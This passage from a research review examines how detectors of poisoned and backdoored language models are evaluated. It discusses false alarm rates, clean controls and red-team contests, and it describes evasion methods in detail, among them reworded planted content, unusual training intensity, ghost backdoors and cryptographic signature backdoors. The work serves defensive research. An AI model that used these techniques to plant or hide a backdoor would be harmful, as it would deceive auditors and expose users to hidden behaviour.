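$$1-(1-p_L)^{30}=0.025,\qquad (1-p_U)^{30}+30\,p_U(1-p_U)^{29}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.1% and 17%. If a tester reports a 3.3% false alarm rate, the true rate could be as much as five times that or as little as about a fortieth of it.

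The eight clean Llama models in the same study produced no false alarms. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate then solves $(1-p_U)^8=0.025$, which gives about 37%. A detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still raise no false alarms on eight of them about once in 25 attempts. Researchers would need to test about 370 clean models without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

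### When almost every model is clean

The false positive rate matters most when poisoned models are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the tested models is poisoned, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the probability that a flagged model is poisoned is

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Sun and colleagues measured a detection rate of 52% and a false alarm rate of 3.3%. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector with those rates would flag about 52 of the 100 poisoned models in a set of 100,000, along with about 3,300 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1.5% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

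The share of flagged models that are actually poisoned depends on the false alarm rate, which is uncertain. At the lower end of the interval for that rate, about 38% of flagged models would be poisoned, and at the upper end, only 0.3%. Running the same detector again would not help much, since it tends to flag the same clean models each time. An investigator would need other evidence, such as what the suspicious strings contain.

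A pass also gives little reassurance here, because it lowers the chance that a model is poisoned only from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000. The detector is much more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a model. If one in ten of the tested models were poisoned, about 63% of the flagged models would be poisoned.

### Clean controls and training seeds

A detector can appear to find poison when it has only detected fine-tuning, so it should also be tested on clean controls trained on the same tasks as the poisoned models. Sun and colleagues had a language model grade poems from 0 to 2 on how well they did the task. The base model averaged 1.91. The clean controls, trained on the same instructions with honest responses, scored 0.81 to 0.89 lower, and every poisoned model scored within 0.10 of its control. A detector that flagged models for writing much worse poems than the base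 model would have caught all six poisoned models in this comparison, but it would also have wrongly flagged every control.

Even a control for the right task can differ from the poisoned model in irrelevant ways. On a story-writing task, the poisoned models scored 0.63 points higher than their controls. The poisoned training responses were fluent and ended normally, while the controls were trained on reference texts that caused them to write until they hit the length limit on every test prompt. A detector could separate the two groups perfectly by response length without detecting any poison. Researchers should check that the honest and poisoned responses are similar in length and quality before trusting a high detection rate.

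Training each model with several seeds also prevents researchers from crediting the attack or the detector with an effect that came from one lucky training run. Sun and colleagues tested whether shortening the poisoned stories while keeping the planted content would strengthen eight of their attacks. It strengthened seven with one training seed and all eight with another, but with a third seed it strengthened four and weakened four. A study with only that third seed would probably have concluded that length made no difference.

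### Keeping the test apart from the tuning

Researchers also need to fix the threshold before they look at the test results. Sun and colleagues set theirs at 0.60 without fitting it to any model's scores, and caught 64 of 108 poisoned models when the search was given the target task. The highest score in any of the 430 clean tests was 0.489. If they had moved the threshold to just above that score, they would have caught 77 models and still reported no false alarms. But that choice would have guaranteed no false alarms in these tests, so the result would be weak evidence about how often the detector would flag new clean models.

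The same search had an AUC of 0.982. AUC is a fair measure of separation across all thresholds, but someone with a single suspect model has to decide at one threshold, and at 0.60 the search missed 44 models.

Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, set their detection threshold using information a tester wouldn't have. They study adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people publish separately and add to a public model. To calculate accuracy, they rank the adapters in the test set from most to least suspicious and flag the top $n$, where $n$ is the true number of backdoored ones. They disclose this choice, which they made to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones. A tester who downloads one adapter doesn't know $n$, so this accuracy is probably higher than anyone would achieve in practice.

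Researchers often tune and test a detector on the same type of attack, a more serious problem that Pitzalis and colleagues address in their main experiment. They trained a simple classifier on the singular values of each adapter's weight changes, which measure how strongly the change acts in different directions. The training data came from one of four backdoor attacks on a news-classification task, and they tested the classifier on all four. They did the same with PEFTGuard, an older detector that uses the raw weight changes.

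| Detector | AUC on the attack it trained on | Average AUC on the other attacks | Lowest AUC on another attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values (*Z-PEFT*) | 0.998 or higher | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Raw weights (PEFTGuard) | 0.996 or higher | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Both detectors score almost perfectly on familiar attacks, but those scores don't reveal that one of them does little better than chance on a held-out attack. Because testers rarely know which attack to expect, they should judge detectors by their results on held-out attacks.

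The audit prompts also need to be kept separate from the poison. Up to 10 of the 30 prompts that Sun and colleagues used to test for planted dialogue also appeared in the poisoned training data. Leaving out all such prompts changed the result for only one of the 108 models. Reusing the wording of the instructions had a much larger effect, most of which a check for exact duplicates would have missed. With paraphrases that shared no four-word sequence with the originals, the full detector's correct reports fell from 55 to 34.

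### Attacks that did not work

Part of that fall occurred because the paraphrases also weakened the attacks, lowering the median attack success rate from 59% to 47%. If researchers expect the detector to flag every model trained on poisoned data, they will count it as failing even when a model barely shows the poisoned behaviour.

Sun and colleagues trained 72 poisoned models by adjusting all the weights instead of an adapter. The attack reached a success rate of 60% in 16 of the 36 models trained at the higher learning rate and in none of the 36 trained at the lower one. The detector named the right task for 15 of those 16. A detection rate over all 72 models would mostly have measured how often the training failed to implant the behaviour.

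Researchers should keep the weaker attacks in the test, though. A model that inserts an attacker's message into half of its responses is still dangerous, and 24 of the 55 weaker attacks in the main experiment scored above every clean test. Researchers should report detection separately for several ranges of attack success, and measure that success on prompts the detector doesn't use. Hughes and colleagues follow the second recommendation in *ToxScreen* by checking the refusal attacks on three sets of harmful requests that weren't used in training or in choosing the models.

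### How intensively the attacker trained the backdoor

An attacker who publishes a finished model chooses both the poisoned examples and how intensively to train on them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the training intensity alone could defeat detectors that do well on standard benchmarks.

They planted backdoors in models that classify text, either film reviews as positive or negative or forum posts as hateful or not. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination they trained backdoored models in three ways:

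| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Attack success reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

All three kinds of backdoor worked. In the main set of models, average attack success was 74% to 91% after conservative training, 75% to 98% after moderate training and 75% to 100% after aggressive training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

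Yan and colleagues then ran three detectors that need access to a model's weights. PICCOLO and DBS search for a string that would make the model misclassify clean inputs, using gradients to improve each guess. The researchers trained the third, a meta-classifier, on 100 models, half of them poisoned, to recognise backdoored models from simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. On 140 models from the TrojAI competition, a standard benchmark, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and correctly classified 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

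The 18 comparisons covered every combination of two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each detector caught in further tests on other models. The first six rows are for a sentence trigger and hate-speech data, and the last is for a word trigger and film reviews.

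| Model | Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | DBS | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 100 | 22 | 20 |
| Electra-Base | Meta-classifier | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 44 | 21 | 47 |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62 | 37 | 57 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Meta-classifier | 100 | 89 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta-classifier | 77 | 17 | 7 |

Conservative and aggressive training seem to evade detection for different reasons. After conservative training, the model's error on the attacker's label remains fairly high even when the true trigger is present, so a search that found the trigger might not recognise it. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar strings, so the search has no gradient to follow. It also moves the weights much further than in any model the meta-classifier learned from.

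Given the last explanation, Yan and colleagues propose including aggressively trained backdoors among the meta-classifier's examples. The clean examples would need equally aggressive training, or the classifier might learn to flag long training instead of poison. The study can't show how large that risk is, because its comparisons of training intensity report only how many backdoored models the detectors caught, not how often they flagged clean models trained just as aggressively.

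The percentages may not carry over to chatbots, because these are small models with a fixed set of labels, and the detectors could try each label as the attacker's target. Chatbot detectors probably still need to be tested on backdoors trained in different ways, because a benchmark that varies the trigger but trains every backdoor in a similar way can miss a detector's complete failure on other backdoors. Most *ToxScreen* models, for instance, have a poison rate 20 times that of the conservative setting.

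### Simple detectors that a new method should beat

An elaborate detector is worth using only if it catches more poisoning than a simple one on the same models and at the same false positive rate. Three simple detectors make good comparisons, and each needs clean controls to establish what normal results look like.

A poisoning detector should be compared with simpler methods. One is to run standard benchmarks and look for an unusual change in any score. The TruthfulQA shifts in *ToxScreen* suggest that this could sometimes work. Another is to measure how far the model has drifted from its base, either in its weights or in its next-token probabilities. Drift picked out the credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall*, but training on clean data causes drift too, so a detector whose score only tracks the amount of training adds nothing to this measurement.

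The third is to give a language model a sample of the suspect's answers and ask whether anything looks wrong. Four open-ended questions were enough to expose every always-on model in *Phantom Transfer*, but this method also raised frequent false alarms. It should do much worse against a backdoor with a rare trigger. According to *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the *ToxScreen* models, most of the models with a single-token trigger showed no sign of the refusal attack when the trigger was absent.

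The choice of judge can change the result of this last method. When Sun and colleagues had two language models grade the quality of the same responses, the main judge repeated its own score 92% of the time on a second reading, but the two judges agreed on only 46% of responses. For some attacks on the dialogue task, one judge rated the poisoned models below their controls and the other rated them above. Both judges were told not to penalise an unexpected name or place, which a judge looking for poison would have to watch for. Even so, researchers who use a language model as a baseline should try more than one and run each on the clean controls.

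Comparisons with simple methods can be unfair. Hughes and colleagues found that three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, while their simple ranking of tokens often did. But the ranking started from a list that contained the trigger, and the gradient-based searches had to find it without such a list, so the result doesn't show which would do better under equal conditions.

### Red teams and blue teams

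A benchmark can test a detector only against attacks its designers thought of. *ToxScreen* and *PoisonForge* consist mainly of attacks not adapted to a particular detector. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, adds a backdoor built to evade detection. Some techniques tested on it could flag poisoned models, but none reliably uncovered the backdoors.

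Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes testing detectors in a contest between two teams. A red team poisons a model, and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. The proposal is mainly about secret loyalties, which may be active all the time or only after the model receives a password.

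The exercise proceeds in rounds. The blue team first sets up the best audits it knows and freezes them, and the red team looks for an attack that evades them. If the red team fails, the organisers give it more poisoned data, the chance to practise against the frozen audits, or access to the model's weights partway through training. Once an attack succeeds, the organisers freeze it and let the blue team improve its audits. If the blue team still can't detect the attack, the organisers give it an advantage, such as more computing power or a hint about the attacker's goal, until it can.

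How well a company protects its training process determines where the teams start. Forethought describes three levels of protection:

| | Audits of the finished model | Safeguards against swapping the model after the audit | Tamper-proof record of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Plan B is closest to the situation of a tester who has the model but not its training data. Forethought would give Plan B about 55% of additional research effort, Plan A 40%, and Plan C 5%. Under Plan C, an attacker could replace the audited model.

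Unlike a fixed benchmark, these exercises would show how much help an attacker needs before an audit fails, and which advantage the blue team then needs for it to work again. If the blue team could win only with a record of the training data, companies would have a reason to start that record early. It would be worth keeping the audits' details secret if the red team won only after practising against them.

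Once a blue team has improved its audits against an attack, that attack is no longer held out, so the improved audits need to be tested on a new one. The organisers should also mix clean models in with the poisoned ones and not reveal how many there are, because a blue team that knows every model is poisoned can win by flagging them all. Ten models from one red team may all depend on the same trick, so catching all ten may show only that the blue team can detect that trick. Estimating how well audits would work against attackers in general would require many independent red teams.

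## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design the poison to evade it. How well this works depends on what the attacker controls. Some of the most alarming results concern attackers who train the model, but people often quote them as if they applied to anyone who can add examples to a dataset.

### Two kinds of attacker

A data-only attacker adds or alters training examples, but someone else trains the model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun et al.) assumes this kind of attacker. An attacker who controls training, such as a dishonest publisher of fine-tuned models, can do much more.

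| Can the attacker... | Data-only attacker | Attacker who controls training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the poisoned examples? | Yes | Yes |
| Choose the rest of the training data? | No | Yes |
| Choose the training method and its intensity? | No | Yes |
| Edit the weights directly? | No | Yes |
| Run detectors on the finished model before release? | Only on a substitute | Yes |

The last row may matter most in practice. An attacker who controls training can run a public detector on the finished model, retrain until the model passes, and then publish it. An attacker who can only poison the data can practice on a substitute model but gets one attempt at the real one, and may not know what else the developer will train it on, or how.

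In tests by Yan and colleagues, unusually gentle or intensive training hid backdoors. Only an attacker who controls training can use this method, because a contributor to a public dataset can't choose the learning rate.

### Varying the planted words

The detector in *Localize-and-Detect* flags a model when one new string appears in at least 60% of its responses to a task. An attacker could try to evade it by wording the planted content in several ways. If 90% of responses contained the planted content and the model used five wordings equally often, each wording would appear in 18% of responses.

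Sun and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew only that repetition helps the detector, and who rotated among five wordings of the content. Two of the three attacks they trained still placed the content in at least 60% of responses, and the detector missed one of those two. In the missed attack, the most common wording, "1997", had fallen from 92% of responses to 42%.

They then tested an attacker who knew that the detector looks for recurring strings absent from the base model's responses. This attacker used alternative wordings with no words in common, and in half of the models also surrounded them with phrases typical of the base model. The attack became less effective in all 12 models. Its success rate fell by a median of 56 percentage points and the detector's score by 24. Only two attacks still succeeded, both without the added phrases, and the detector caught them both.

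One of the two exceeded the threshold by four responses out of 90. Its most common new string had changed from "michael", part of the planted name, to "timing". Such incidental words make varied wording less effective than expected from the simple arithmetic. The detector also caught 13 of the 15 successful attacks that planted varying members of a category. In most of the category models it caught, the deciding string was an incidental word such as "shiny".

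Sun and colleagues warn that the 12 attacks don't show that the detector resists this attacker, because ten of them no longer worked well enough to test it. The detector caught the other two, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%. Four of the 12 models also used configurations that had failed even before the attacker changed the wording. The researchers designed the attacks before they settled the detector's final rules, so an attacker who knew those rules might do better. All the targets were names, which have few natural paraphrases. An opinion can be worded in far more ways, so an attack that targets one might lose less of its effect when reworded.

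### Planting what the base model already produces

The attacker can also exploit the rule that ignores words the base model uses. Three of the successful attacks planted "Birds" in poems, and the detector missed two of them.

Comparing how often each model uses a word would probably expose these attacks, since one of the missed models mentioned birds in 92% of its poems. However, clean controls would be needed to show how large an increase is normal. The attacker is also limited to planting content that the base model already produces, which allows praise for a well-known politician but not an invented product name.

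An attacker could also try to keep the target task off the detector's shortlist. Rewording rarely achieved this, as the right task stayed in the top three for 11 of the 12 models. Sun and colleagues mention two other ways: choosing a task that isn't on the tester's list, and keeping the model's next-token probabilities on the task close to the base model's. Their test with the target missing from the list shows that the first usually works.

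They didn't test the second, but a strong attack doesn't have to produce a large average divergence. The score averages over up to 64 positions, so content that changed the probabilities at only one position would add at most about 0.011 nats to a full-length comparison. The target tasks in the experiments typically scored more than 20 times that, so most of their score must have come from broader changes in how the model wrote.

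### Training a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged

An attacker who controls training can penalise a backdoor's side effects directly. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues trained what they call ghost backdoors, which are meant to defeat detectors that look for changes on ordinary inputs. The training rewards the planted behaviour when the trigger is present. On clean examples, it penalises any difference from a frozen copy of the base model in output probabilities and some internal activations.

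The researchers tried this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using two kinds of trigger and two objectives. The results depended heavily on the objective.

| Objective | Success with the trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tone, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model | About 68% | Only about 3% of responses were negative without the trigger |
| Suppress refusals, all four models | About 9% | Matched ordinary backdoors reached about 39% |
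| Either objective, 8-billion-parameter model | 0–1% | General abilities collapsed |

The first two averages aren't directly comparable, because only the first leaves out the collapsed model. Without that model, the average for refusals would be about 12%, still far below the average for ordinary backdoors. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal change needed to switch off refusals. On HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, the collapsed model scored 25%, the same as guessing, while its clean control scored about 78%.

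When the attacker's objective was a negative tone, ghost backdoors seem to have worked about as well as ordinary ones in the two smallest models. They succeeded on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts, compared with 83% and 85% for the strongest ordinary backdoors. A third model, with 7 billion parameters, learned the ghost backdoor with one kind of trigger (67%) but not with the other (4%). Ghost backdoors roughly double the computing power the attacker needs.

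Hughes and colleagues measured the method's effect on attack success and general abilities, but they report no results from running a detector on these models, so their experiment doesn't show how much harder the method makes detection. It should weaken tests that compare a suspect model with its base model on ordinary prompts. It might be less effective against detectors that search for the trigger itself, including the curvature score from the same paper, because the backdoor still has to respond to the trigger.

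Fine-tuning on clean data changes a model's answers to ordinary inputs, so a supposedly specialised model that answered almost exactly like its base model could stand out among clean controls. A tester who flagged only unusually large changes would miss it.

### Keeping the averages and changing the relations

A data-only attacker can also exploit the tester's choice of statistic. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) studies attacks that change how often two features occur together but leave the frequency of each individual feature unchanged.

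Suppose a language model writes 100 reference letters, of which 50 are for women and 50 contain strong praise. The table shows how the letters could change without affecting either total.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong praise, before | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Lukewarm, before | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Strong praise, after | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Lukewarm, after | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The overall rate of strong praise is still 50%, but it has fallen to 30% for women and risen to 70% for men. In general, let $P_{11}$ be the share of outputs with both features, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares with each one. The correlation between them is

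$$\phi=\frac{P_{11}-pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

The attack changes $P_{11}$ without changing $p$ or $q$. In the example, $P_{11}$, the share of letters that praise a man, rises from 0.25 to 0.35, so the correlation rises from 0 to 0.4. No test of $p$ and $q$ separately can detect this, however many letters it includes.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two kinds of image generator. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each configuration and used automatic classifiers to label the features in the generated images. The correlation between high cheekbones and a male face rose from −0.14 to 0.44 in one generator and from −0.06 to 0.16 in the other. In all six attacks on pairs of features, the correlation changed significantly in the intended direction, but none of the 12 individual feature rates changed significantly.

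The evidence that the individual rates stayed the same is limited. In one comparison, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% across the 20 models, so a test with ten models per group could reliably detect only a shift of about 16 percentage points or more. The mathematics guarantees unchanged rates in the poisoned training data, but a generator reproduces those data only approximately, so the rates in its outputs could still shift.

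Some other statistics did change. A standard score of how closely generated images resemble the training images differed significantly in three of the six comparisons, getting worse in two and better in one. Mohus and colleagues reply that a real victim wouldn't have clean models to compare with. That is probably true, but without clean models the victim also couldn't tell a planted correlation from a natural one.

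The attack also needed a lot of data. Its effect was statistically significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the training images, but not at 5%. In the paper's worked example, the researchers replaced 58% of the images. The attack was less reliable for continuous features. When the researchers tried to strengthen the correlation between two average colours in one generator, the correlation fell slightly and both averages rose.

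A tester can respond by measuring relations between features as well as the rate of each feature, but a hundred features form 4,950 pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, a tester who examined each pair separately would need a p-value of about 0.00001, which a rank test can't reach without roughly 99,000 clean controls. Using the largest change among all pairs as a single statistic would bring the minimum back to 19 controls, but to be detected, a planted change would then have to exceed the largest accidental change in 4,950 pairs. The attacker can also choose features that the tester never thought to label.

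Detection is easier when the prompt specifies one of the two features. A tester can ask for letters about men and women with otherwise identical details, then compare how often each group receives strong praise. This requires only two averages, but the tester has to suspect that the candidate's sex might matter. Nobody has yet tested associative poisoning on text, and Mohus and colleagues leave this for future work.

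### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The strongest theoretical result on evasion comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which proved that an attacker who controls training can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

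Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ the backdoored one. For every tester $D$ that can only query the model and whose running time is at most polynomial in a security parameter $n$,

$$\left|\Pr[D\text{ flags }\tilde h]-\Pr[D\text{ flags }h]\right|\le \operatorname{negl}(n)$$

The left-hand side is the detector's advantage, and the right-hand side shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. For large $n$, an efficient black-box detector therefore flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often.

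The construction uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier, which behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. A tester can set off the backdoor only by forging a signature. If forging were no easier than guessing a 128-bit number, the chance that a trillion queries would set it off would be below one in $10^{26}$. The earlier bound of $np$ on a tester's advantage also relies on the trigger being too rare for the tester to hit.

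A tester with the weights might notice that the network contains a signature check, which this construction does not hide. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box result for a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose weights are generated randomly and stay fixed. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

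Later work has extended the white-box result. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), one extension covers arbitrary neural networks and language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a white-box construction that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern networks but presents full white-box undetectability only as a conjecture.

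### Why the theorem doesn't cover poisoned data

Neither of the 2022 results shows that poisoned data alone can produce an undetectable backdoor. In one, the attacker builds the signature check into the model, and in the other, the attacker chooses the random numbers. A data-only attacker would have to use training examples to teach the model to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves doubt that data poisoning could achieve white-box undetectability. They cite methods that find poisoned examples by the unusual activity these cause in a network, but a tester would need the training data to use them.

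Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more direct argument. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the rule affects training only through the labels of a set of examples $S$. Training produces a model, and whether the backdoor fires on an input $x$ gives a yes-or-no answer:

$$h_S(x)=\text{fires}(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

If the backdoor works, $h_S$ correctly separates triggers from other inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. So if nobody can efficiently learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

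Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using number sequences as triggers. When the secret rule was learnable, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The models had memorised most of their training examples but did not generalise to new ones.

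This argument is about reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko says is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone testing a model before release usually lacks. A fixed secret phrase is among the easiest rules for a model to learn, but a black-box tester may never guess it. A data-only attacker therefore doesn't need cryptography to defeat most black-box tests, as long as the model behaves normally without the phrase.

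Access to the weights can help a defender obtain the missing examples. In another experiment, the backdoor fired only if an input contained all of the attacker's secret strings, which numbered up to ten. Kaneko's defender searched the model for inputs likely to produce the attacker's response, then labelled them by whether the backdoor fired. These examples were enough to learn the rule when it involved up to eight strings, but usually not when it involved ten. The defender had to know the attacker's response beforehand because the search targeted it.

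### Does stealth cost the attacker strength?

If stealthier attacks were also weaker, that would help testers, because the attacks they missed would do less harm. The 12 reworded attacks fit this pattern, as do the refusal attacks in *ToxScreen*, which became much weaker when the training penalised side effects.

Part of the pattern in *Localize-and-Detect* arises because success and detection share the same 60% threshold. An attacker who put one phrase into half of the responses could escape detection and still count as having failed. The search for planted text did not flag five of the 12 reworded models, even when it was given the right task. All five count as failed attacks, though some may still have produced the planted name often enough to matter.

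Other results show little or no trade-off between an attack's strength and its ability to evade detection. The attack that planted birds in 92% of poems escaped detection at nearly full strength. The backdoors that Yan and colleagues hid by changing the training intensity still worked on at least 74% of triggered inputs on average. Associative poisoning can strengthen a correlation without changing the individual rates, so a stronger attack is no easier to detect for a tester who measures only those rates.

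With a triggered backdoor, the attacker wants a strong effect on triggered prompts and a weak one on all others. The two effects tend to rise together when the same weights affect both, but clean examples or a training penalty can separate them. The signature construction separates them completely, so an attacker who controls the model need not weaken the backdoor to evade black-box tests.

The direct evidence on data-only attackers against language models comes from 15 models that Sun and colleagues trained to evade their own detector. It suggests that evasion often weakens an attack, but one of the four attacks that still succeeded also evaded the detector. A better test would compare equally strong attacks, some designed to evade a detector and some not, at a fixed false positive rate. Hughes and colleagues have released their poisoned models, so running existing detectors on the ghost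 backdoors would be an easy first step.
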